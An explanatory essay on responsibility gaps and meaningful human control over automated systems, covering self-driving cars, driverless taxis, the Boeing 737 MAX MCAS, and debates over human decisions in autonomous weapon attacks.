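| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits | Knowledge, capacity, opportunity and motivation for each role |

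The first three gaps concern answering for something that has happened, while active responsibility concerns what people should do beforehand. Active responsibility can fail because people don't recognise a duty. A manager, for example, may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that protecting users' privacy is not her job. It can also fail when people know their duty, as when soldiers who know the law of war still use a new weapon illegally because they lack technical training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

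Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that tracing helps with all four gaps. This is easiest to accept for culpability and active responsibility, since tracing requires people who can foresee harm and know that they will answer for it. With a self-driving car, it should keep a driver whom nobody prepared for her task from being scapegoated, without letting everyone involved go unpunished.

Closing the two accountability gaps requires more than the original condition, because the gaps depend on who understands the system. Public agencies used to leave many decisions to case managers who dealt with citizens directly. Digital systems move much of this discretion to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that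 some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. An engineer at such a contractor could meet both parts of the 2018 condition while the person who lost her benefits got no answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want public officials themselves to remain able and motivated to understand and explain what their institution does. This requirement is sensible, but stricter than having at least one informed person somewhere in the chain.

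Some gaps in culpability may be acceptable. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept similar failures of AI if the tolerance for failure is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that not every harm needs a culprit, but reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care for AI involves. They also worry that engineers would set their own standard. In medical negligence cases, they note, courts have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion, partly because that opinion may reflect its members' interests.

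### Are control gaps the real problem?

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp went further in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) and denied that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, restate the argument and extend it to organisations. They define a responsibility gap as a situation in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue that this definition contradicts itself:

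1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
4. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to attribute.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people believe in responsibility gaps because they overlook two possibilities. There may be nobody to blame, because what happened was an accident or everyone involved had an excuse. Or somebody may be indirectly to blame, such as the negligent engineers of a driverless car. They also reject Sparrow's comparison of his imagined weapon to a human who would immediately face a charge of war crimes for doing the same thing. In their view, a machine that cannot respond to moral considerations is more like a young child, whom nobody blames.

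They argue that the control gap matters instead. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and an agent has a control gap if its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. For an automated system with people around it, this means that neither the person nor the machine can act on reasons the system should respond to. The drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he gets into his car. A sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes, without any negligence, has no control gap, since the risk she imposed on others was acceptable.

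The idea has the advantage of identifying danger before anyone is hurt. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps, which they compare to van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility. They list four ways to do it:

- make the machine a moral agent;
- give its operators meaningful human control;
- add safety barriers;
- restrict the circumstances in which it operates.

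Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count some of these restrictions, such as a separate lane for automated vehicles, as ways of *achieving* meaningful human control, so the disagreement is partly about words.

The charge of incoherence depends heavily on how a responsibility gap is defined. If it is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible, the concept isn't contradictory, because the definition doesn't require blame to be fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably call such a case an accident, but then they agree with defenders of the concept that it can occur and disagree about whether it is a problem. Veluwenkamp (2025) has since suggested, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, revising the concept by splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

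Another reply concerns the victims. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* discusses how people harmed in such cases can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement about how much these attitudes matter to responsibility. Someone who thinks a victim's resentment can be appropriate even without a proper target will reject the first step of the argument, or at least deny that fitting blame always gives anyone a reason to attribute it. The argument also does not address gaps in accountability. A citizen who is not told why she lost her benefits has a complaint whether or not anyone is to blame.

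In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024) propose that users lend a machine their right to act, so that it acts on their behalf. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, they also object that the control-gap account would permit a machine as soon as it made fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines, since people forgive some flaws as part of being human. This answers the objection but leaves open how much lower the level should be.

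The problem of many hands affects control gaps too. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if an artificial agent has a control gap, the people who design, make or regulate it must have failed in their duty. But each of them might do their part carefully and reasonably expect someone else to deal with the dangers that arise when the parts are combined. To close the gap, someone has to know that it exists and that closing it is their job, which is roughly what the tracing condition requires.

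## Whether high automation and strong human control are compatible

Giving the machine more to do can close a gap in human control. If a driver falls asleep at the wheel, neither she nor an ordinary car can act on her reasons for staying on the road, but a car that detects she is asleep and pulls over can. Cases like this suggest that automation and human control can increase together.

### The compatibility argument

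The general argument has four steps:

1. The better a system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, the more meaningful control people have over it, provided that someone understands it and answers for it.
2. Automating a task can make a system respond better to those reasons and facts.
3. Automation can do this without removing the person who understands the system and answers for it.
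4. So people can have more meaningful control over a system while steering it less.

Automatic emergency braking is a simple example. Suppose a child runs in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers about 21 metres before she touches the brake, compared with about 4 metres if an automatic system reacts in 0.3 seconds. The driver has a decisive reason not to hit the child, and the car with the automatic brake responds to that reason better even though she does less. The engineers who understand the brake can still answer for its faults.

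The argument shows that high automation and strong human control can coexist, but not that automation usually strengthens control. Sometimes automation weakens it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) discusses MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and its designers believed that MCAS could not fail. The manual therefore did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. MCAS made the aircraft less responsive to the pilots' reasons and left the pilots without the understanding they needed.

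Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are similarly cautious about weapons. They leave open the "conceptual possibility" that highly autonomous weapons could remain under meaningful human control, but only after technical and institutional advances and only in suitable kinds of operation.

Step 1 is disputable. Tracking and tracing began as necessary conditions, which a system either meets or fails, but the argument works only if they come in degrees. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio deliberately treated them as matters of degree because designers need criteria for comparing systems. But a system can then improve on one criterion and get worse on the other. A large neural network might recognise cyclists much better than older software did, while fewer people understand how it will behave. We can't tell from the argument whether human control over such a system has increased, and cases like this may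 be common.

### A scale of near and distant reasons

An engineer comparing how well two systems respond to reasons has to know which reasons to look at. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. It runs from proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake, which are close to a single action, to distal reasons, such as plans, values and laws.

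The scale builds on a model of driving that the traffic psychologist John Michon published in 1985. Michon distinguished three tasks, each coordinating and limiting the one below it. Strategic planning includes deciding where to go, tactical manoeuvring includes deciding when to overtake, and operational control consists of steering, braking and accelerating.

| Reason, from nearest to furthest | Michon's task | Who typically has it |
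|---|---|---|
| The intention to brake | Operational control | The driver |
| The intention to overtake a lorry | Tactical manoeuvring | The driver |
| The plan to drive home | Strategic planning | The driver or a passenger |
| The speed limit | None | The government |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use Michon's model to define control. A vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and she loses control only when it responds to none of them. They think this definition is too easy to satisfy. A person would count as being in control if the car carried out her most general plan by a process that she neither understood nor could influence. Software would also count as being in control if the car did what the software computed. The definition therefore leaves out a difference between people and software that matters a great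 deal for responsibility, since only people can answer for an accident.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take the idea of distance from the philosophy of action, especially Michael Bratman's theory of plans. Bratman held that people form intentions about the future as parts of larger plans, which help them coordinate their actions over time and with other people. Someone who has planned to drive home does not keep reconsidering where to go. The plan also rules out intentions inconsistent with it, such as taking the motorway in the wrong direction. Joseph Raz had argued that rules and norms organise people's intentions in a similar way, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw on this to extend the scale beyond the driver's own mind to the laws of her country.

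One action can have several reasons, some more immediate than others. A car may turn right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, because she is going home, and because she wants to sleep before an important day at work. Donald Davidson called this the "accordion effect", since an explanation can expand to include more of these reasons or contract to the most immediate one. People also often have a plan without having any of the more immediate intentions. For example, a train passenger intends to arrive at a certain time but forms no intentions about braking.

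Distance on the scale depends on both time and complexity. Distal reasons usually come earlier, and they affect what the car does only through more proximal ones. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a vehicle on Mars that receives its commands about 14 minutes late has the same scale as a car on Earth. But ordering reasons by time may give a different result from ordering them by complexity. A ban on driving through red lights is old and simple, while a courier's plan for the day is recent and complicated, so it is unclear which is more distal.

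### The 2016 Tesla crash

The scale clearly explains what went wrong in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry and the car's driver died. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had behaved within its known limits and that the driver had not supervised it properly, despite several warnings.

Judged only by the driver's proximal reasons, the car would have been under good control. It turned when he turned the wheel and slowed when he pressed the brake, and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also planned to arrive alive, and the car did not respond well to that plan. It could not detect the lorry, and it failed to register that the driver was in no state to intervene, although he had not touched the controls for a long time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a better car would have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored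 its warnings.

The crash therefore involved a control gap. The driver had left the driving to the car, so he was no longer acting on his plan to arrive safely, and the car could not reliably act on that plan for him. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation would have increased human control.

Less automation might have increased it too. A driver who has to steer has to watch the road, so he would have had a better chance of seeing the lorry. The crash shows that a car can do enough of the driving that its driver stops paying attention, but not enough to keep him safe. Designers can avoid this by automating either more or less. Shneiderman quotes the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, which criticised automation introduced "because we can" without enough thought for the human element. He adds that the name "Autopilot" suggested more than the car could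 do, and that its designers had let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention. Changing the name or enforcing the warnings might have made the car safer without making it more automated.

### Two rules for conflicting reasons

If a car is to respond to reasons at several distances, it needs a way of dealing with conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example of a procedure with two rules:

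1. Let a proximal reason guide the car only if no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells the story they use to illustrate the rules. Lucy wants to drive home herself, and her car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over and avoids it, because her intention to keep going conflicts with the more distal reason of getting home safely.

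Suppose another driver, also on her way home, wants to drive at 70 km/h where the limit is 50. The car does not act on this intention, because it conflicts with the limit, which is more distal. Her plan to get home does not conflict with the limit, because she can get home at 50. The plan is also more proximal than the limit, so the car acts on it. If she had wanted to drive at 40, the car would have let her.

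The rules need some interpretation even here, because they cover conflicts between reasons but not whether a particular way of acting on a reason is acceptable. For example, driving home at 60 would also carry out her plan. The rules give the right result only if the car must act on the chosen reason in a way that respects all the more distal ones.

Now suppose the same driver has a passenger who is bleeding heavily, and the hospital is 10 km away. The journey takes 12 minutes at 50 km/h and a little under 9 minutes at 70. What the car should do depends on where her reason for hurrying belongs on the scale. If it is just her plan for this journey, the speed limit is more distal and the car stays at 50. But nearly everyone also values saving a life, and that value might be more distal than any traffic rule. The speed limit itself would then fail the test, because it would conflict with a more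 distal reason.

The rules leave open whether a reason that has failed the test can still exclude others. If it can, the speed limit still excludes the driver's intention to do 70, and the car has to choose its own speed to save the passenger. If it can't, the car does 70, as the driver intends.

The value of life supports both driving faster and driving slower. Driving faster might save the passenger, but the speed limit exists partly to protect pedestrians, and a car needs nearly twice the distance to brake from 70 km/h as from 50. Whoever programs the car has to decide how much danger to pedestrians the passenger's life can justify. The scale doesn't help with that decision because it measures distance, not importance.

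Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that the two rules favour safety and society's regulations over individual freedom, and that other rules could give users more control. So the procedure determines what a car should do once someone has ordered the reasons, but it is based on the assumption that distal reasons should take priority.

That assumption is often reasonable, since people make plans and laws partly to protect themselves from momentary impulses. But a traffic rule can be wrong for the situation. In an example from Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a driver may be right to swerve over a solid line to avoid a collision. If challenged, she can explain herself to a judge, who may accept that breaking the rule was necessary to prevent a greater harm. Mecacci and colleagues doubted that automated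 vehicles of the foreseeable future would be able to judge when breaking a rule is justified, and thought it debatable whether a similar form of accountability could work for machines.

For the hospital case, this suggests a car that normally enforces the limit but lets the driver override it, records the override and leaves her to justify it afterwards. This would increase direct control. It would probably also increase meaningful human control, because the driver knows about the passenger and the car may not, so more automation does not always make a system respond better to reasons.

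Kozlovski raises a different difficulty, that reasons do not always settle what to do. He uses Raz's example of someone choosing whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be strange to claim that they are *exactly* equal in value. He argues that current proposals for tracking, including the scale, do not deal with such choices. A car that gave every reason a number could always find that one option was better or that the options were tied, but only by assuming that all reasons can be measured in the same unit. Many choices on the road are probably like this, such as whether to take a faster route or one that disturbs fewer residents. The choice may not matter much for one car on one evening, but it matters when a company makes it for every car in a city.

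### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Shneiderman, a computer scientist who works on user interface design, treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a design can be high or low on each. Engineers often assume instead that people must lose control as machines gain autonomy. He traces this assumption to a list of ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman thinks the SAE levels for cars are based on the same mistake.

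His example of pain relief in hospitals shows how this works:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a timer prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and hospital staff monitor the devices |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine sets the doses from body sensors, activity and the time of day |

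The sensors in the machine that sets doses by itself do not measure how much pain the patient feels, and better software might not fix this. The trigger lets the patient signal that pain, so keeping the patient involved makes the automation work better. The software also protects the patient from dosing mistakes.

Phone cameras are a more familiar example. They set the focus and exposure automatically, but the user sees a preview and can tap a face if the camera has focused on a bush behind it. The user has more control over the result than most people would have with a fully manual camera.

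Shneiderman's scheme supports the claim that high automation and strong human control are compatible, but he means something different by control, so his scheme and the whole-system account differ on which devices have both. He takes human control to be mostly users' ability to understand, direct and correct a device. He therefore classes airbags and anti-lock brakes as high in automation and low in human control, because they act too fast for anyone to intervene. On the whole-system account, an airbag could be under strong human control, since it responds to the occupants' reasons for wanting to survive and its engineers can answer for it.

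Shneiderman says that designers should aim for high levels of both human control and automation "often, but not always", so he doesn't treat low human control as a fault in every case. His followers are sometimes stricter. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats the combination of high autonomy and low human control as a problem, and gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before anyone can react. That worry is fair for trading, but as a general rule it would also count airbags as a problem, since they deploy without human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) stays closer to Shneiderman and lists both excessive automation and excessive human control as dangers.

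Automation and control are different dimensions, but they may still be related in practice, as height and weight are. To find out whether more automated systems tend to leave people with less control, researchers would have to measure both across many systems. Shneiderman says that such measures are still needed. His examples show that good designs exist, but he chose many of them because they are good. In 2020 he classed the self-driving cars of the time as highly automated with inadequate human control, and he thought that cars with enough of both might arrive by 2040.

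Ezio Di Nucci's book *The Control Paradox* (2020) is less optimistic that high automation and strong human control can be combined without a trade-off. People often introduce new technology to increase their control over a task, but they have to hand over part of the task to do so. In Di Nucci's words, quoted by Constantinescu (2025) in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". Di Nucci adds that trying to gain control also increases the risk of losing it. In his view, people who delegate successfully remain in control without having to control the task directly. This develops the distinction between having control and controlling that he and Santoni de Sio drew six years earlier.

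The apparent conflict between high automation and strong human control largely disappears if we distinguish, as Constantinescu does, between control over a process and control over its outcome. Someone who lectures abroad through software that translates her speech in real time gives up control over the process, since she no longer chooses the words. But she gains some control over the outcome, because the audience can understand her. If she doesn't know the language, however, she can't tell whether the software has changed her meaning, so she may believe she controls the outcome when she can only hope that she does.

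A person who hands over a task can lose the ability to tell how well the machine performs it, which complicates the argument that high automation and strong human control are compatible. The department that installed automatic lights can see whether they work, but a passenger in an automated car may notice that she has arrived and not that the car passed a cyclist too closely.

### Driverless taxis

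In 2026, Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. As in an ordinary taxi, the passenger chooses the destination but does not steer. The important change is that no driver is there to see an obstacle, understand a police officer's gesture and answer for the driving. Whether people have kept meaningful control depends on how well the rest of the system does these things.

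The scale helps identify what to examine. A passenger who feels ill has a proximal reason for the taxi to stop soon, and the taxi should find a safe place to do so. Her more distal reason is to arrive unharmed. The city also has reasons, such as keeping the way clear for ambulances. A taxi could follow the route perfectly and still respond badly to any of these reasons.

A low crash rate would be good evidence that a self-driving taxi responds to the people around it, but weaker evidence about how it handles rare situations. It would be little evidence about whether the taxi obstructs ambulances, because a stationary taxi can block a street without hitting anything.

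Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city. Three hundred taxis stop at junctions and ask the company's remote staff for help. If 20 people are on duty and each request takes two minutes, the last taxi waits half an hour. Every taxi has behaved cautiously, but together they have blocked the streets when ambulances may need them most. The company could prevent this by programming the taxis to cross dark junctions without asking, having more staff on call, or agreeing with the city on a way to clear the fleet from the streets. Two companies could therefore run identical cars and have very different degrees of control over them.

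Answerability also works differently in a fleet. An ordinary taxi driver understands and answers for his own car and driving, but knows nothing about most other drivers' mistakes. In a fleet, the same few engineers may understand and answer for thousands of cars. They can use what they learn from one near miss to improve all the cars, but a single mistake of theirs can also affect them all. A driverless fleet can therefore meet the tracing condition better than a large number of human drivers if someone at the company has enough knowledge and authority. Without such a person, it can fail the condition on a much larger scale.

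### Whether control becomes too cheap

Critics can make the same complaint about the whole-system account as about Michon's model. Almost every machine responds, at least indirectly, to somebody's reasons. Even the Tesla of 2016 responded to its driver's wish not to steer, its engineers' instructions and its maker's plan to sell an attractive car. If responding to any one of these were enough, human control would be nearly impossible to lose.

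The account requires a system to respond to the *relevant* reasons. The driver's wish not to die was plainly relevant, and the Tesla did not respond to it well enough. The account also requires someone to understand the system and be accountable for it. These requirements are harder to meet than Michon's.

However, the answer works only if somebody decides in advance which reasons are relevant. Otherwise, a company could always find some after an accident that its car had followed. Even if the company chose them beforehand, it might leave out the difficult ones, so the list should come at least partly from someone else, such as a regulator. Veluwenkamp's criticism also applies, since the scale ranks intentions, plans and laws by how distal they are, regardless of whether they are good reasons, so a plan to take revenge on a neighbour ranks the same as a plan to visit him.

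Counting only good reasons would create a different problem. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. It seems that a car should follow some bad plans because its user is entitled to make them. Stricter requirements on the system can fix an account that makes control too easy to achieve, but beyond a certain point they take control away from the person in the car.

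### Whose control increases

According to the compatibility argument, people can have more control over a more automated system, but those people need not be its users. Control might pass from users to companies and lawmakers even as the total increases.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of John, who is on his way home when his car slows down at the scene of an accident. He knows he has a duty to help, but he is tired and tries to drive on. The car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services, and tells him to put on his safety vest and get out. It has responded to a legal duty that is more distal than his plan to go home. They say they are not recommending such cars, and that people can reasonably disagree about which reasons a car should track. But on their account, John's car could be under strong meaningful human control even though he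 can only obey it.

In a democracy, John had some influence over the law that his car enforced, but much less over the manufacturer. Mecacci and colleagues discuss cars that imitate human drivers, including their habit of speeding on certain roads. This might make the cars easier for other drivers to predict, but the designers would in effect have changed a law that a parliament approved, and they could do so overnight through a software update, without a vote.

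The opposite policy, in which people have to adapt to predictable machines, has drawbacks too. Mecacci and colleagues mention speed limiters, which restrict drivers' freedom, and wearable devices that could buzz to warn pedestrians of danger. Pedestrians did not choose to have automated cars on their streets, so asking them to adapt seems unfair. An expert group advising the European Commission likewise said that automated vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users, not the other way around.

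Automation can also give users more control over their lives. Santoni de Sio and Fossa distinguish a person's freedom to make her own driving decisions, her freedom to pursue a good life by being able to travel, and her opportunity to influence transport policy. They argue that delegating driving can both infringe on and support users' autonomy. A blind person who can take a driverless taxi to work gains a great deal of mobility without giving up any driving decisions, but someone who loves driving might lose more than she gains.

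A citizen shares influence over policy with millions of others, and it takes years to have an effect, so in this respect it is a poor substitute for a steering wheel. According to a description of Di Nucci's book in The Living Library, he sees a similar problem in representative democracy. People delegate power to politicians to be better governed, but many then feel powerless, which could be one cause of populism. A driver may likewise resent a car that serves her interests well if she has no way to object to how it does so.

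This objection shows that the compatibility claim is incomplete, but doesn't refute it. Anyone who says that automation has increased human control should say whose control has increased, over what, and whose has decreased.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Removing the driver also removes someone who might have noticed a failure that the designers never thought of. A car can have procedures for sensor faults and for a driver who doesn't respond, but those are failures that somebody foresaw. Bainbridge argued that unforeseen failures are a major reason for having people in industrial plants.

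The poor record of human supervision weakens this objection but does not remove it. A person who catches one unforeseen failure in ten is still better than nobody, unless her presence causes other accidents, for instance when she overrides the machine when it was right.

Whether high automation and strong human control are compatible depends largely on whether the machine can enter a safe state by itself. Shneiderman cites lifts, which once had human operators and now have several independent safety systems, doors that open only at a floor, and override controls for firefighters. A lift can stop when it detects almost any fault, and its passengers will usually be uncomfortable but safe. Cars are more difficult because stopping on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, and aircraft cannot stop in flight.

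It also matters whether people can undo the damage. Shneiderman notes that trading programs have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but that market managers with adequate records of the trades can often repair it. Nobody can reverse a pedestrian's death. For devices that must act too quickly for human intervention, he recommends very careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring after release. Monitoring is the most relevant of these to unforeseen failures because it can reveal them while they are still rare, though too late to protect the first person harmed.

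High automation and strong human control are therefore easiest to combine where the surroundings are predictable, the machine can stop safely and people can reverse most mistakes. Elsewhere, those who argue that the two are compatible need some way for a person to intervene, though that person need not be in the vehicle. Shneiderman imagines regional centres, similar to air traffic control, that would manage the flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and change speeds in bad weather. Such a centre could do what no driver could and slow every car in a region when the first few behave strangely on ice, though it would be much less likely to save the first of those cars.

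### Reasons that machines cannot recognise

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a car can follow the two rules without itself understanding distal reasons, because the people in the system can recognise those reasons and designers can build responses to them into the technology. They are answering the objection that machines may not understand human life well enough in the near future. The car would seem to need such understanding, since it would have to recognise that a passenger is bleeding, that she might die, and that this conflicts with the speed limit. They reply that this objection confuses the machine with the system.

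Simple devices can already respond to human reasons. Shneiderman describes an aircraft interlock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. The gauge measures only strain, but it lets the aircraft respond to an excellent reason for not engaging reverse thrust in the air, which is that doing so could kill people. A speed limiter that reads the limit from a digital map also responds to the reasons of the authority that set the limit. In the hospital case, an ambulance dispatcher could hear the driver's account over the phone and lift the limit for that journey.

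The reply is convincing for reasons that designers can foresee. An alcohol interlock, which tests a driver's breath before the engine will start, is meant to prevent deaths, and on most nights it does so well. It would also stop a man who has been drinking from driving his family away from a wildfire. The interlock follows a rule that someone derived from its purpose, even when the two conflict. Only someone who knows about the fire can correct this, so the system needs to let that person override the interlock in time.

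As AI improves, the car may take over some of this work. A system that could interpret the driver's explanation might lift the limit without a dispatcher. But it would then decide when a person may break the law, and somebody would have to answer for it when it lifted the limit for a driver who was lying or kept it in place for one who was telling the truth.

The reply also changes what the compatibility claim means. If dispatchers, remote staff and road authorities supply the understanding that the car lacks, the car is highly automated but the system as a whole is not. People have stopped steering and now do other work, much of it out of the passenger's sight. If a company removed the driver and then cut back on these people too, the system would be even more automated, and the compatibility argument would not show that anyone was still in control.

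## Whether a human must decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon

Weapons are the hardest test of the idea that people can control a machine without steering it. A battlefield is unpredictable, partly because the enemy tries to deceive the weapon and jam its radio link. Stopping is often safer for a weapon than for a car, since a drone that holds its fire over a town usually does no harm. But a ship whose missile defences stop firing may sink. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about whether a person must decide on each attack or whether decisions made before launch can be enough.

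### A decision close to each attack

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that control is meaningful only if a human operator takes a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Someone who launches a weapon in the morning and lets it search for targets until evening has not taken such a decision about a target it strikes that afternoon.

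Asaro argues from human rights and the law of war that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in the particular case, and that the legal rules on distinction and proportionality depend on people who can interpret them. He compares this with a criminal trial, where a defendant should have a human judge even if a computer could reach the same verdicts. O'Connell focuses more on timing and conscience. She thinks that nobody should decide on a killing long before it happens, and that a program has no conscience that might stop it from killing.

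One reason to require human approval for each attack is that later decisions can use newer information. Israel's Harpy NG, which looks for enemy radars, can circle for up to nine hours. A lorry carrying a radar at 40 km/h covers 20 km in half an hour, so a radar that stood in an empty field at launch may be parked beside a hospital when the weapon finds it. An operator with a picture of the area could notice the hospital. But limiting how long and how far a weapon may search also reduces the risk of relying on old information. If a weapon searches one field for two minutes, the decision to launch it comes shortly before any attack.

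Time limits don't answer the argument from dignity. Robert Sparrow, who had argued from responsibility, later added that killing someone in war must be compatible with acknowledging them as a person. He thinks that when a weapon selects its own target, nobody has really decided whether that person should die. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a robot attacking an enemy combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Her comparison seems to miss the complaint, which is directed at the people who sent the robot.

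Artillery is a harder comparison for Asaro and Sparrow. A gunner who shells a trench has not considered any of the soldiers individually, and few people think that this alone makes the attack wrong. Asaro and Sparrow could answer that somebody did decide to attack those soldiers as a group. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a particular column of tanks may also have decided to attack a group, even if the weapon picks which tank to hit. Whether that decision meets their requirement depends largely on how many targets, and how much time, a single "attack" can include.

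### Control before launch

Mark Roorda, a scholar of military law, thinks that a weapon can remain under sufficient control even if no operator takes part when it attacks, provided the commanders who deploy it have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. He argues that commanders who follow such a procedure will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, they have made a conscious and culpable decision and are responsible for what it does. He sees no gap in responsibility in either case.

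This leaves out the commander who follows the procedure but is surprised by what the weapon does. Suppose she checks the area and sets a short search time, but the weapon still mistakes a tractor for a tank. Roorda could call this an accident, like a shell that lands off target. That is fair if such weapons rarely surprise careful commanders, but if they often do, the procedure has not given her the control it was meant to.

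Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, gave Roorda's side some support in 2019 by describing how armed forces already distribute control. In the six phases of NATO's targeting cycle, staff set objectives, select and vet targets, analyse which weapons would suit them, assign forces, carry out the mission and assess the results. In a planned air strike, intelligence officers have usually identified the target, and planners and lawyers have considered the likely harm to civilians, before the pilot takes off. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see what it hits. If meaningful control required the person who releases the weapon to have all the relevant information, much ordinary air warfare would not be under meaningful control.

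Ekelhof's account gives a good reason not to look for all the control in one person. It doesn't show that distributed control is adequate, because existing practice may be poor. A pilot can also break off an attack when a radio message warns that a bus has arrived. Removing the pilot takes away that opportunity unless someone else can call off the attack.

The Dutch government defended a position close to Roorda's, the "wider loop", on which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher, object that this works only for targets known in advance, such as a bridge. Armies also look for targets of opportunity, which nobody can vet beforehand because their locations are not yet known. The radar on the lorry is such a target, and commanders planning the attack nine hours earlier would know little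 about what would be next to it.

### Why present procedures are not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack from a distance in space and time. They also agree that rules and official roles help determine who is in control, since an officer can be responsible for an outcome partly because her position gives her a duty to prevent it. But they reject his assumption that current procedures will be enough for any future weapon.

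Their reason is that a procedure cannot by itself give commanders the understanding and sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires. Better training would help with both. It would not address the worry of Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement armies consider acceptable. An army that loses engagements because its officers take time to deliberate has a reason to redefine "proper procedure" so that they deliberate less.

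Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that, with the robotics of their time, a weapon that can start an attack without human supervision in an unstructured environment is not under meaningful human control. Such weapons could not follow the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that the law requires of the people behind them, or adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield. Telling civilians from soldiers would not be enough, because in many present-day conflicts a weapon would also have to tell other civilians from those who seem to have joined an armed resistance.

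They do not list the technical and institutional advances that might let future weapons pass, but their two conditions imply most of them:

- The weapon has to make the distinctions that its surroundings call for, or stay in surroundings that call for few, such as open sea without civilian shipping.
- Its behaviour has to change when the commander's reasons change, for example through a recall signal or an early expiry time.
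- Commanders need enough training to understand what the weapon can do and where it fails.
- At least one person has to combine this understanding with the knowledge that they will answer for the result, which the division of labour between programmers and commanders can prevent.

The technical part of the verdict may become outdated sooner than the institutional part. Machines recognise objects much better than they did in 2018, and they could keep improving. Proportionality is a different problem because it requires weighing expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, which depends on the commander's plan. For example, destroying a bridge may have great military value before the enemy crosses it and none afterwards, but the weapon's cameras would not show that its value had changed.

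### Matching control to the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that what operators must be able to do should depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They think that both sides look for one rule to fit every weapon. Requiring an operator to decide on each attack would rule out missile defences that hardly anyone objects to, while accepting control at the planning stage as enough would permit weapons that circle over a city all day.

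Whatever the weapon, they want people to keep three roles. A human must be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. There must be someone a court could fairly convict if the weapon did something criminal. And a moral agent, which a weapon is not, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to specify what this requires in practice.

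| Level | What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Always |
| 3 | Approves each target that a program selects | Planned attacks on known targets, or places without civilians |
| 4 | Supervises and can abort | Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming shells |
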